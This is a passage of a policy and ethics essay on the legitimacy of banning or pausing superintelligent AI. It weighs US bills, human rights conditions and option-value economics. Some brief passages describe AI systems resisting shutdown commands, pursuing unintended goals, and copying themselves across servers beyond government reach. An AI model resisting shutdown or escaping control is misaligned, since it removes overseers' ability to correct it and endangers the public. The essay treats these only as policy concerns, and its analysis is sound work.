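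It is harder to say whether this shows that a state has no right to stop the company. In 2007 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that dying patients have no constitutional right to unapproved drugs, even if no approved treatment is left. Many people find that ruling cruel, because the drug endangers only the patient who wants it. A superintelligence would also endanger people who don't want it, so the harm principle allows the state to interfere.

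The argument from lost lives is mostly about whether a ban is wise. It becomes an argument about legitimacy if the ban continues after the danger has passed. The state would then be keeping people from a cure without protecting anyone, and Mill's principle would no longer permit the ban. Supporters of a permanent ban have to argue that the danger will never pass, or that nobody could tell if it had.

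### Worldwide enforcement

ITIF also argues that the bill would give China a strategic advantage and do nothing to remove the underlying risks, because Chinese developers would carry on. This claim is a little too strong, since American companies are among those most likely to build a superintelligence and a national ban would at least stop them. But it is a fair reason to think a ban has to be worldwide, and in 2023 some critics of an AI pause argued that a lasting worldwide ban would lead to tyranny.

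They pointed out that any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich. Governments have not managed to eliminate tax havens, although a country gains far less by becoming one. The cost of breaking the ban would also keep falling, as chips got cheaper and researchers found ways to train the same system with less computation. If training a dangerous system costs $1 billion now and the cost halves every year, it will cost about $1,000 in 20 years. Inspectors who once had to watch a few large data centres would then have to watch everyone with a decent computer. The human brain uses less power than most incandescent light bulbs, so no obvious law of nature would keep intelligence expensive.

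To stop the cost from falling, governments would have to restrict research, as MIRI's draft treaty would. To catch people who broke the rules, they might need to monitor private computers everywhere, probably under some kind of world authority. If that authority became a dictatorship, no free country would be left to resist it or take in refugees, so it might last much longer than past dictatorships.

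Much of the enforcement of a permanent ban would fall on people who aren't building superintelligence, which is an objection to the ban's legitimacy as well as its wisdom. Stopping a company from training a superintelligence prevents harm to others, but reading the files of a million accountants to find one hidden developer is much harder to justify. A ban that was proportionate in its first year could therefore become disproportionate by its thirtieth, even if the law hadn't changed.

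Governments have, however, stifled technologies without becoming tyrannies. From the late 1970s until 2013, no American utility began building a new nuclear reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding safety requirements that made reactors more expensive, though high interest rates and weak demand for electricity also discouraged utilities. The United States probably grew more slowly as a result, but it didn't need a police state to enforce the requirements. Regulators in the West have similarly made it very difficult to test vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers.

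AI might follow the same pattern. Researchers tend to gather in a few cities, near investors and skilled colleagues, and if regulation breaks up one of these clusters, it doesn't simply form again in the country with the weakest laws. The $1,000 figure also depends on researchers continuing to find savings at the same speed. If a ban drove most of the money and talent out of the field, the cost would fall more slowly and inspectors would have fewer people to watch.

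The comparison is only partly reassuring, because American regulators made new reactors rare while France and China went on building them. Making superintelligence rare would not be enough if a single one could kill everyone. The nuclear slowdown is also only about 50 years old, so it tells us little about a ban meant to last for centuries. Rules that pile up gradually are much less frightening than a police state, but they can be less accountable. Congress never voted to stop the construction of reactors, so there was no single decision that voters could ask it to reverse.

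Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone, respond to the charge that a ban would be tyrannical in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They say that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons, and that banning one more would add little to state power. Because training a leading AI system currently takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, they argue, enforcing a ban now would intrude on the average person no more than controls on nuclear weapons do. They accept that a laptop might be enough to train such a system in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving, but they think humanity doesn't have to let that happen.

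This answer weakens with every year that governments delay. It also involves much of what the critics fear, since it avoids searching laptops by restricting research. That has a precedent too, because American law treats the design of nuclear weapons as secret even if a private citizen works it out alone. In 1979 the government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, which its author had put together mostly from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case when a newspaper printed similar information. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that the United States remained a democracy throughout, though their critics can reply that the secret got out anyway.

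### Controls in the hands of a bad government

Even if a ban required only modest enforcement, an agency would have to run it, and an agency that decides who may use large amounts of computing power has leverage over much of the economy. A government already weakening its courts and elections could use that leverage to stay in office, for instance by refusing chips to a hostile newspaper or finding out what its opponents were working on.

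Enforcing limits on AI chips could require more intrusion than enforcing limits on uranium, though supporters of strict controls often compare the two. Governments have restricted uranium for decades without oppressing the public. But uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, making bombs and making electricity, and inspectors don't need to know how people use the electricity. Scientists, film studios and banks can all use the same AI chips, and an inspector checking whether one of them is training a forbidden system may have to look at what it is running on them. Nobody has yet shown how to detect only the dangerous uses while keeping the others private.

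The wording of the law could make this worse. The first summary by Sanders and Casar covered AI that could disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A hostile official might say that a chatbot was undermining the government if it helped people organise a general strike. The later definition that Common Dreams quotes mentions only overthrowing the government, which is much safer. But a future Congress could restore "undermining", and a department would already exist to enforce it.

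This objection would apply even if the ban were excellent policy. An elected government's right to coerce people depends partly on whether they can remove it, so a measure that helps the government avoid removal undermines the authority behind the measure itself. But the objection is to who holds the controls, so it has less force if judges or foreign inspectors can overrule the agency.

Supporters of a ban can reply that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, even if it worked exactly as its builders intended. Suppose that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first one and its director refuses to give it up. Congress could order him to and the president could send the army, but the superintelligence could by assumption defeat the army. The director could then ignore the constitution, and elections would continue only if he allowed them, even though a democracy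 had built the system.

One way out would be for AI to improve slowly and for many people to control each generation of it, so that no new system could overpower all the earlier ones combined. But the most advanced systems need very expensive hardware, and spreading them widely would make them easier to misuse. Another way out would be to build a superintelligence that protected democracy and refused orders to overthrow it. It would also have to resist attempts to change its purpose, so its builders might be unable to correct a mistake in its design.

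The reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but someone who thinks it is a century away will worry more about the inspectors, since governments have often abused ordinary powers. The two dangers could also occur together. A state that controlled the chip supply and had closed its private laboratories would be well placed to build a superintelligence in secret. The reply therefore works only for a ban that binds governments as well as companies, which is what *If Anyone Builds It* proposes. A ban that exempted the armed forces would leave the most dangerous version of the technology with the people best able to use it against everyone else.

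### Punishing what nobody can define

A criminal law has to make clear what it forbids. In 1972 the US Supreme Court struck down an ordinance in Jacksonville, Florida, that let the police arrest people for being "rogues and vagabonds" or "habitual loafers". The Court held that the ordinance gave ordinary people no fair notice of what was illegal and left the police free to arrest almost anyone. A law that sends developers to prison for up to 20 years for building superintelligence might face the same objection.

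According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released its Astra model the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI about as capable as a person. If he was right, Astra might have been illegal under the sponsors' first definition, which covered systems that merely match people, but legal under the later one. The U.S. president has told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, so the government may soon use almost the same term for all AI, including ordinary chatbots.

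The later definition is still far from clear. It refers to human performance across most domains, but doesn't specify whether the human is an average adult or a leading expert, or how to count the domains. A program that only proves theorems could count as a superintelligence if 60 of the 100 domains listed were branches of mathematics, but as a specialised tool if mathematics were listed only once. Bostrom declines to give a precise definition of superintelligence because his calculations don't depend on exactly where the line falls, but whether someone is sent to prison under a ban would depend on it.

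The sponsors' other criterion, the ability to plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, is difficult in a different way because nobody can safely test for it directly. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that gave longer sentences to people with previous convictions for crimes involving a serious risk of injury. Judges had been estimating how risky a typical version of each crime would be, instead of looking at what the defendant had done. A jury that had to decide whether an AI system could disempower humanity might also have to rely heavily on imagination.

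This argument concerns legitimacy more directly than the other three. Even people who agree that superintelligence would be a disaster, and that Congress may forbid it, can think it wrong to imprison someone under a rule she could not have understood. But the objection is to a law's wording, so better wording might answer it.

Many criminal laws also contain terms that are vague at the edges. Drivers go to prison for recklessness, although no statute can describe every reckless way to drive. In 1913 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected a similar complaint about competition law, pointing out that people often have to judge a matter of degree correctly or face punishment. In the 2015 case, the Court said it had no general objection to laws that depend on how risky a person's actual conduct was. Like someone driving at twice the speed limit, a company that sets out to build a machine far cleverer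 than any human can hardly complain that the law's boundary is vague.

Congress could also base the ban on a compute threshold, a limit on the amount of calculation used in training, as it would for the bill's temporary pause. The department could then rule in advance on difficult cases. But a low threshold will ban harmless systems, and developers may be able to build a superintelligence without reaching a high one.

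Setting a computation limit is particularly awkward for a permanent ban. A limit that Congress writes into law in 2026 will probably be much too high by 2046, because developers will have learned to do more with less computation. Congress would have to keep voting to lower it, which it may be slow to do, or let the department revise it. If the department revises it, the law would be clear on any given day, but an unelected official would decide what counts as a crime.

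## The case for compulsion only under strict conditions

Someone who finds both sides partly convincing can hold that the state may force developers to stop, but only within limits, which should be stricter the harder the measure is to undo because every authority is sometimes wrong. If a government mistakenly closes a harbour for two weeks, the merchants lose two weeks' trade, but if nobody can correct the mistake for 20 years, they lose about 520 times as much. To keep the expected loss from its mistakes the same, a government that accepts a one-in-ten chance of being wrong about the short closure would have to be about 99.98 per cent sure before ordering the long one. This calculation leaves out the harm that the closures prevent, so a grave enough danger could still justify the long one on weaker evidence.

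### A five-dollar fine

In 1902 smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, during an epidemic that killed about 270 people in neighboring Boston. A state law let local boards of health order vaccination when necessary for public health. The Cambridge board ordered it for everyone who had not been successfully vaccinated in the past five years. Adults who refused owed a five-dollar fine, somewhat under $200 in today's money.

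Henning Jacobson, a Lutheran pastor, refused vaccination. He insisted that it had no medical value and might even infect him, according to the introduction to a university edition of the case, *Jacobson v Mass*. A local court fined him, and he appealed up to the US Supreme Court, which ruled against him by seven votes to two in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905).

Justice John Marshall Harlan based the ruling on the police power, a state's general power to restrict liberty to protect public health, safety and welfare. He reasoned that liberty can't mean freedom from all restraint, because nobody would be secure if everyone could act regardless of the injury to others. He concluded that a community may defend itself against an epidemic. Jacobson had wanted to present evidence that vaccines were useless or dangerous, but Harlan held that when medical opinions conflict, the legislature may choose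 which to believe.

Harlan also wrote that courts should strike down a health measure that has no real connection with public health or plainly invades constitutional rights. They should also step in if a board acts arbitrarily or goes far beyond what public safety requires. He refused to read the law as covering an adult whose health would make vaccination dangerous, because he thought requiring it would be cruel. Jacobson hadn't shown that he was such a person.

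The ruling supports a ban on AI less strongly than it may seem to. Cambridge had an actual outbreak, and a determined objector could pay the fine and stay unvaccinated. A federal law that imprisons developers for up to 20 years to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened is very different. The police power also belongs to the states, so Congress would have to rely on narrower powers, such as its power to regulate interstate commerce. On the other hand, a limit on training is less intrusive than a vaccine, because it only restricts what people do with machines and puts nothing into their bodies. A hostile superintelligence would also endanger far more people than one unvaccinated pastor did.

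Harlan's limits were loose as well. They ruled out absurd or flagrant measures and left almost everything else to legislators and their experts. In 1927 the Supreme Court cited his ruling when it upheld compulsory sterilisation in Buck v. Bell.

### Eight conditions

Human rights lawyers have since set out tighter limits. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, protects freedoms such as expression and movement but lets states restrict them for certain purposes. In 1984 experts met in Siracusa to work out when a restriction is acceptable, and the UN Economic and Social Council published the result as the *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985). The Principles are not legally binding, and a company training a model may not be exercising any right in the Covenant. They are still a useful test because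 their drafters were thinking of governments that claim to face an emergency.

Public health ethics has a similar rule, the least restrictive alternative. If a woman with infectious tuberculosis keeps missing her treatment, a health officer should first send a nurse to watch her take the tablets, and detain her only if that fails. James Childress and colleagues made this one of their five conditions for overriding liberty in *Public Health Ethics* (2002). Ross Upshur, a doctor and ethicist, adds a duty of reciprocity, under which a city that confines people for everyone's benefit should help them with food and lost wages.

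Put together, these sources give roughly eight conditions:

1. Basis in law: a published law authorises the measure and is clear enough to follow.
2. Legitimate aim: the measure protects something like public safety or other people's rights.
3. Necessity: there is a pressing need, and nothing milder would meet it.
4. Proportionality: the measure does not cost more than the harm it prevents.
5. Equal treatment: it applies alike to everyone who poses the same danger.
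6. Time limit: it lasts no longer than the danger does.
7. Review: an independent body can overturn it.
8. Remedy: people it has wronged can get redress.

The necessity test in the Siracusa Principles allows "no more restrictive means than are required". Even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, the Principles limit a measure's severity, duration and geographic scope to what the threat strictly requires.

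San Francisco's response to plague in 1900 shows why equal treatment should be a condition. The city quarantined Chinatown, drawing the boundary around Chinese homes and shops but leaving out white-owned buildings on the same blocks. Rats and fleas could move between these buildings, so the boundary was probably useless against plague as well as unfair to the Chinese residents. A federal court struck the quarantine down.

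The last condition depends most on whether a measure is reversible. If a court decides that a fine was wrong, the treasury can return the money, but no court can restore twenty years of lost research or bring back a patient who died waiting for it. When redress is impossible, the same eight conditions therefore require a hearing before the measure takes effect and stronger evidence at that hearing.

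### A permanent ban, a conditional prohibition and a pause

Three of the proposals already described make good test cases: the Sanders and Casar bill's permanent ban, the same bill's pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, and the Future of Life Institute's prohibition.

The pause has the clearest legal basis because it uses a compute threshold. The permanent ban and the Institute's prohibition both depend on a disputed definition of superintelligence, and the Institute's conditions for lifting its prohibition are also vague. This is less serious than vagueness about what is forbidden, because people would not be imprisoned for misjudging whether scientists had reached a consensus.

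All three have a legitimate aim, since few government aims are more important than preventing mass death. But a department might later prolong the pause for a purpose other than the one that justified it, such as protecting jobs or pleasing companies already in the market.

The permanent ban is harder to justify as necessary, because the bill itself contains a milder alternative, the charter. If the new department can judge other advanced systems, a developer may fairly ask why it couldn't also examine a superintelligence and refuse it. The sponsors' best answer is that nobody knows how to test a system cleverer than its examiners. That may well be true today, but the ban is necessary only while it remains true. The Institute's prohibition avoids this problem by ending when the science has changed. The pause's weakness is that it would stop every system above the threshold when officials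 could instead stop only the dangerous ones. Its defenders can reply that no regulator yet exists to tell them apart, but this excuse gets weaker the longer Congress takes to create one.

The pause restricts many harmless systems for what should be a short time, while the permanent ban restricts a few very dangerous ones indefinitely. Either could be proportionate in its first year if the danger is real. If the ban later became disproportionate, as its critics expect, nobody would have to check whether it was still justified, whereas the Institute's prohibition at least keeps that question open.

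All three measures formally apply to everyone, but a pause on development favours companies that already have powerful systems if they can keep selling them while newcomers can't develop their own. The permanent ban and the Institute's prohibition are fairer in this respect because nobody has a superintelligence to sell.

The permanent ban does not meet the time-limit requirement. The Institute's prohibition has a test for lifting it but no end date, so it might never end. The pause meets the requirement only weakly, because officials control the condition that ends it. A bill Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) has an even weaker limit. It would halt the building of new data centres until Congress enacts a law to protect the public from AI, so the halt would never end if Congress did nothing. A sounder pause would end when the regulator was ready or after, say, 18 months, whichever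 came first, unless Congress voted to extend it.

The Institute's statement does not provide for review or remedy, which is understandable in a short public statement but would be a serious gap in a law. A developer convicted under the permanent ban could appeal, and a court could strike the law down as unconstitutional, but courts do not usually consider whether an old law is still a good idea. The pause could also harm a company, and no court would find that the company had been wronged, because the law would have worked as Congress intended.

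### Who would certify that the danger has passed?

A condition for lifting a control depends on who decides whether it has been met. The regulator could decide, but it would lose much of its work if the control were lifted, and the public would blame it more for one disaster than for many delayed cures. Scientists at AI companies have the conflict of interest that defenders of a permanent ban complain about. Independent examiners could have one too, depending on who pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave their highest rating to many bonds that later collapsed.

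Repeated applications are a further problem. Suppose an examiner correctly rejects an unsafe design 95 per cent of the time, and companies submit 20 unsafe designs. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one design gets through is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

An examiner who is right 95 per cent of the time would therefore probably let a catastrophe happen. A law could reduce this risk by allowing a design to be reconsidered only when there is new evidence, and by requiring several examiners who use different methods.

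The burden of proof also matters. Human rights law generally requires the state to justify a restriction, whereas Hansson would require whoever imposes a risk to justify it. If nobody can prove either that a system is safe or that it is dangerous, the first rule lets the company continue and the second stops it. Drug law divides the burden sensibly. The state had to justify requiring approval for medicines in general, and each manufacturer must then show that its own product is safe and effective. A law on superintelligence could divide the burden the same way.

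Scientists and an elected legislature could also split the decision according to what each is good at. The scientists would estimate the chance that a system would kill everyone, and the legislature would decide whether to accept that chance. Scientists are not trained to judge whether a 1 per cent chance, for example, is too high. People in other countries would still have no vote on whether to accept it.

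### Laws and bills with limits built in

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already contains a limited power to restrict general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about such a risk, the European Commission can require the developer to reduce it. Where necessary, the Commission can have the model restricted, withdrawn from the market or recalled.

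Before doing so, the Commission may open talks with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. A developer that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which can also cancel the fine. But the Act sets no expiry date for a restriction, and it controls access to the European market rather than training. A company could keep running an unreleased model in a laboratory in California, and a recall would come too late for weights the developer had already published.

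*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, proposes tighter time limits. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, use or release of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a catastrophic risk must be a foreseeable risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

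The Secretary could issue a provisional order first and make a full finding later. If he served one on 1 March, the company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and he would have to decide within 30 days of the request. He would bear the burden of proof at that hearing. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April. A final order would last 90 days, and he could renew it only by making a new written finding on the facts at the time. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it, and he must lift it once they are met or the imminent risk has passed.

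There is no limit on the number of renewals, so a series of Secretaries could keep a model off the market for ten years. That would take about 40 renewals, each with written reasons and a report to Congress. This is much more demanding than a permanent ban, which stays in force without further action.

The bill does less well on review. Apart from constitutional challenges, no court could examine a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If he shut a company down for six weeks and then let the order lapse, he might never have to defend it before a judge. Courts could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not just because they thought he had misjudged the risk. He would also decide whether his own criteria for lifting an order had been met. Companies with the largest AI budgets would have to hire licensed private verifiers to assess them, and Congress's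 auditors would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent. The bill also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it fails the equal treatment condition for the government's own models.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the House by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use it after certain incidents, such as a system resisting a shutdown command or pursuing a goal nobody intended. These incidents need not have hurt anyone. The order would have to be proportionate, so it might only require the company to slow a system down or disable one of its abilities.

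A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Unlike orders under the FRONTIER Act, these would not expire. But the company would have to preserve the model's weights, so it could switch the system on again if the order proved to be a mistake. That makes a wrongful shutdown much easier to undo than a wrongful deletion under the Sanders and Casar bill, which would allow orders to delete a superintelligence.

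Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that officials were far more likely to misuse the power than to stop an emergency with it (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). That risk is a good reason to give the orders an end date. Thierer also expects companies to meet the government's minimum standard and then stop trying to be safer than their rivals. This worry applies to almost any safety standard, including those for cars, which became much safer anyway.

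Neither bill has become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, hoped for a committee hearing in November.

### Dangers that arrive too fast

Supporters of a ban can object that a dangerous system might cause harm before officials can issue written findings and hold hearings. The two American bills partly address this by letting officials act first and explain afterwards. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order takes effect when the company receives it, and the Secretary can skip the usual warning if there is no time for one.

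This doesn't help if officials have no grounds to act until it is too late. Suppose a laboratory is training a system that could copy itself onto thousands of computers within hours of completion. There may be no proof of imminent catastrophe on the last day of training, and an order to shut the system down may be useless a day later. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to have more power to close safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials might have to wait even longer, because an incident must already have occurred outside structured testing. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the Hugging Face attack, which prompted much of the interest in the bill, began during a test and so might not have counted.

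The better reply is that the eight conditions don't require governments to wait for an emergency. The Siracusa Principles require "actual or imminent danger" only for measures that suspend rights beyond the ordinary limits. An ordinary restriction must meet a "pressing public or social need", among other requirements. Building codes, for example, require fire exits before there is a fire, and few people would say this violates human rights. A legislature could likewise forbid training AI above some threshold in advance, provided it had good evidence of danger and had to reconsider the rule regularly.

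But a time limit also creates a risk that an order will lapse because officials are distracted, and a company may then publish a model that no later order can recall. A law could prevent accidental lapses by requiring the renewal vote several months before the expiry date, though legislatures have often renewed expiring laws with little scrutiny. Anyone who thinks the first mistake with superintelligence would leave no chance to correct it will still find this protection weak.

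### Correct procedure and unjust results

A government could also satisfy every condition on the list and still do something terrible. The people who decide whether a measure is necessary and proportionate share the beliefs of their time, and they often rely on the same experts who proposed it. Harlan's deference to medical opinion did little harm in Jacobson's case because the doctors were right about smallpox. By the same reasoning, he would have upheld a foolish measure if most doctors had believed in it.

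Defenders of the conditions can reply that several of them concern the substance of a measure, not just its procedure. The Siracusa Principles also forbid interpreting a restriction in a way that would jeopardise the essence of the right concerned. Compulsory sterilisation completely removes a person's freedom to have children, so it would fail this test however many hearings she had. But the test protects her only if the judges recognise that she has the right, and judges who saw her as a threat to the public might not.

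Time limits and remedies are more dependable, because they can work even when the initial judgment is wrong, as long as later officials can recognize and correct the mistake. If Congress paused AI development for two years on bad advice, it could let the pause lapse and compensate the companies. But a patient might die in the second year for lack of a drug that AI would have found, so even a well-designed pause can do some irreversible harm.

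## Which mistake would be harder to undo, a wrongful ban or a wrongful release

A legislature that doesn't know whether an AI system is safe can ban one that would have done a great deal of good, or allow one that kills people. Either mistake can do permanent harm, which weakens the case for risking whichever is easier to correct.

### The price of keeping a choice open

A government that refuses to let loggers clear a virgin redwood forest can change its mind next year, but one that agrees can't get the forest back. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that comparing the average payoffs of logging and preserving undervalues preserving if the government will later learn more about what the forest is worth. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) reached the same conclusion about a ring road that would destroy public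 forests around Paris. Even a planner who doesn't mind risk and cares only about average payoffs should therefore pay something to keep the choice open.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. A planner either develops a piece of land now or leaves it alone, and before the second period she learns how valuable each use is. Let B(1) be the second-period benefit if the land is developed and B(0) the benefit if it isn't. If she developed it at the start, she gets B(1) whatever she learns. If she waited, she can take whichever is larger. The option value is

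E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]},

where E stands for the expected value, an average weighted by probability. In words, it is the average result of choosing with knowledge, minus the result of choosing whichever use looks better on average. It can't be negative, because knowledge never forces anyone into a worse choice. But it is zero if she learns nothing, or if nothing she could learn would change her mind. And even a large option value doesn't settle the matter, since waiting may cost more than the option is worth.

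Releasing an AI system seems hard to undo, much like cutting down a forest, and this seems to favour restraint. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar argument about environmental law in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, he advises them to buy an "option" to prevent it later. But a precaution can also be irreversible, as he points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). A country that burns less coal may build more nuclear reactors, which create lasting hazards of their own, and it can't recover the money it spends on cleaner factories.

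Sunstein also observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. But a permanent loss isn't always serious, and hardly anyone minds losing a wisdom tooth. Each side therefore has to show that what it fears losing is important, as well as showing that a release is permanent or that a ban wastes years nobody can recover.

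In some cases the theory implies that a government should delay regulating. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, models a government that can permanently cut emissions of a pollutant to zero, at a cost it never recovers, while the harm from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably. Uncertainty raises the level of harm that justifies acting. If the discount rate is 4 per cent and the harm varies by about 20 per cent a year with no trend, his formula doubles the level that an ordinary cost-benefit test requires. A permanent ban on AI is a similar policy, so this result is a problem for its supporters. They can reply that pollution does its damage gradually, so waiting a year adds only one year's emissions, whereas a single release of the wrong AI system might do all its damage at once.

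### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has an AI system that is safe with probability 0.8 and unsafe with probability 0.2. Releasing it would bring the world a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a harm of 300 if it is unsafe. The government can allow the release now, ban the system permanently, or order a pause that does a harm of 10 but reveals whether the system is safe.

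| Choice | If the system is safe (0.8) | If it is unsafe (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause, then decide | 90 | −10 | 70 |

Release has a higher average payoff than the ban, but the pause is worth far more than either because it lets the government release the system only if it is safe. A pause that revealed nothing would be worth 10, since the government would lose some value to the delay and then face the same risk as before. The remaining 60 of the pause's value is option value, which comes from avoiding a loss of 300 one time in five.

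Now suppose that with probability *q* the pause never ends, even if the system is safe. The pause is then worth

80(1 − *q*) − 10.

Immediate release is better than the pause only when *q* is above 0.625. Above 0.875, the pause is worse than even the permanent ban, because it carries a loss of 10 and is very unlikely to end. So a person could believe that a pause is more likely than not to become permanent, as some critics fear, and still prefer it to immediate release.

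The threshold depends on how bad an unsafe release would be. If the loss is 400 instead of 300, releasing now has an expected value of zero. If the loss is larger, releasing now is worse than a permanent ban, so it can't be the best choice at any value of *q*. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would usually put the loss far above 400. They may still care whether a pause ends, because they want the cures too, but pessimism about governments gives them no reason to release the system today.

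Bostrom's figures lead almost to the opposite conclusion. If only people now alive count, success adds about 1,360 years to the average life and catastrophe takes away 40. With the same 20 per cent risk, releasing now has an expected gain of 1,080 years. A pause that caused no loss through delay and revealed everything would have an expected gain of 1,088(1 − *q*) years, so it would be better only if *q* were below about 0.7 per cent. Much of the disagreement about pauses may therefore come from how people weigh extinction against delayed cures, and very little from their views of governments. Some people would also refuse to measure extinction and delayed cures on one scale. Sunstein describes a similar view about extinct species, which is that many people think losing a species differs in kind from losing money.

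### If the pause reveals little, or a rival goes ahead

A pause is less valuable if it might not settle whether the system is safe. Let *s* be the probability that it does. If it doesn't, the government falls back on the original gamble, worth 20. Overall, the pause is worth 10 + 60*s*, so it beats immediate release only if *s* is above one in six. The pause's two weaknesses also add up. If *s* is one half, immediate release becomes the better choice once *q* passes 0.4.

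Arrow and Fisher assumed that people would learn more about the forest over time, whether or not anyone cut it down. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". The assumption is reasonable for redwoods, because economists can study the demand for wilderness while the trees stand, but it is doubtful for AI. Researchers could use a pause to study existing models, but if dangerous behaviour appears only in larger ones, they might learn very little about it in ten years. They would learn more if the law let them build a larger system in a secure laboratory and banned only its release, though this would not help if the system is dangerous before release.

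A rival's release can also make a pause less valuable. Suppose that, with probability *r*, a foreign company releases an equivalent system during the pause. The world then takes the original gamble anyway and also loses 10 from the delay. The pause is worth 70 − 60*r*, which is better than releasing now unless *r* is above five in six. If the rival is less careful and its system is unsafe with probability 0.4, its release is worth −60 on average, and the pause becomes the worse choice once *r* passes about 0.36.

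This assumes that a prompt release at home would stop the rival from releasing its own system, perhaps by taking its customers. If the rival would release it anyway, hurrying doesn't remove the danger and may add another. The example also counts everyone's gains equally, wherever they live. A government that mostly wanted to stay ahead of other countries would be much more alarmed by a rival's success and quicker to conclude that it must not wait.

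### What governments could not take back

In the example, nobody can undo a release. How far this is true of real AI depends on what a government would have to do if it changed its mind. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI when they want to, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

He rates four as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and the refusal of states to accept inspections. Six are difficult to reverse, such as the spread of AI chips to places where nobody can track them and the growth of an economy that depends on AI. He considers the other five almost impossible to reverse. Two of these are the discovery of more efficient ways to train AI and the discovery of entirely new methods that need far less computation. The other three are the development of catastrophically dangerous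 models, their release, and their release in a form that can run and copy itself without human help.

The case for the rating is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so inspectors could easily find the training site but might never find the users. If the model could also copy itself from server to server, governments might have to consider extreme measures. Barnett cites a RAND report on setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere and shutting down the internet, and he doubts that even these would be enough.

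His rating for a dangerous, unreleased model is more surprising, since its owner could presumably delete it. But training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a suspicious foreign government that all of them are gone. So even a successful deletion might not restore trust between the countries. That would be a serious problem for a treaty, though much less serious than the model being released.

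Barnett works at MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, and the system of restraint he wants to preserve is based on that treaty. His ratings are judgements rather than measurements. A critic might object that he counts too many models as catastrophically dangerous. He includes models that someone could modify to cause a catastrophe and models that could substantially help to develop a dangerous successor, so a model could meet his definition without ever hurting anyone. He also rates only the ways governments could lose the power to restrain AI, and leaves out the ways they could become unable to lift the restraints.

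If a company keeps a model's weights and sells access through its own servers, it can withdraw the service in an afternoon, provided nobody has stolen the weights. A wrongful release of such a system might be easier to correct than a wrongful ban. But the company couldn't undo any harm the system had already done, and if that harm were extinction, it would have no chance to act.

Waiting also makes some controls harder to impose. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three to sixty each year. At the slower rate, a system that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^24 in about two years, and at the faster rate in about seven months. He adds that nobody can say where the points of no return lie, so he recommends tracking chips, keeping their manufacture concentrated in a few places, and making companies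 report what their models can do. These steps would not halt development. They would impose some burdens now to preserve the ability to act later, much as Arrow and Fisher would advise, although people who worry about governments controlling computing power will think those burdens greater than Barnett does.

### Moratoria that people lifted

The other unknown is *q*, the chance that a pause continues although the system is safe. Past moratoria give some evidence about *q*, but a long list of lasting bans wouldn't by itself show that governments fail to lift mistaken ones, since some may have lasted because the activity really is dangerous.

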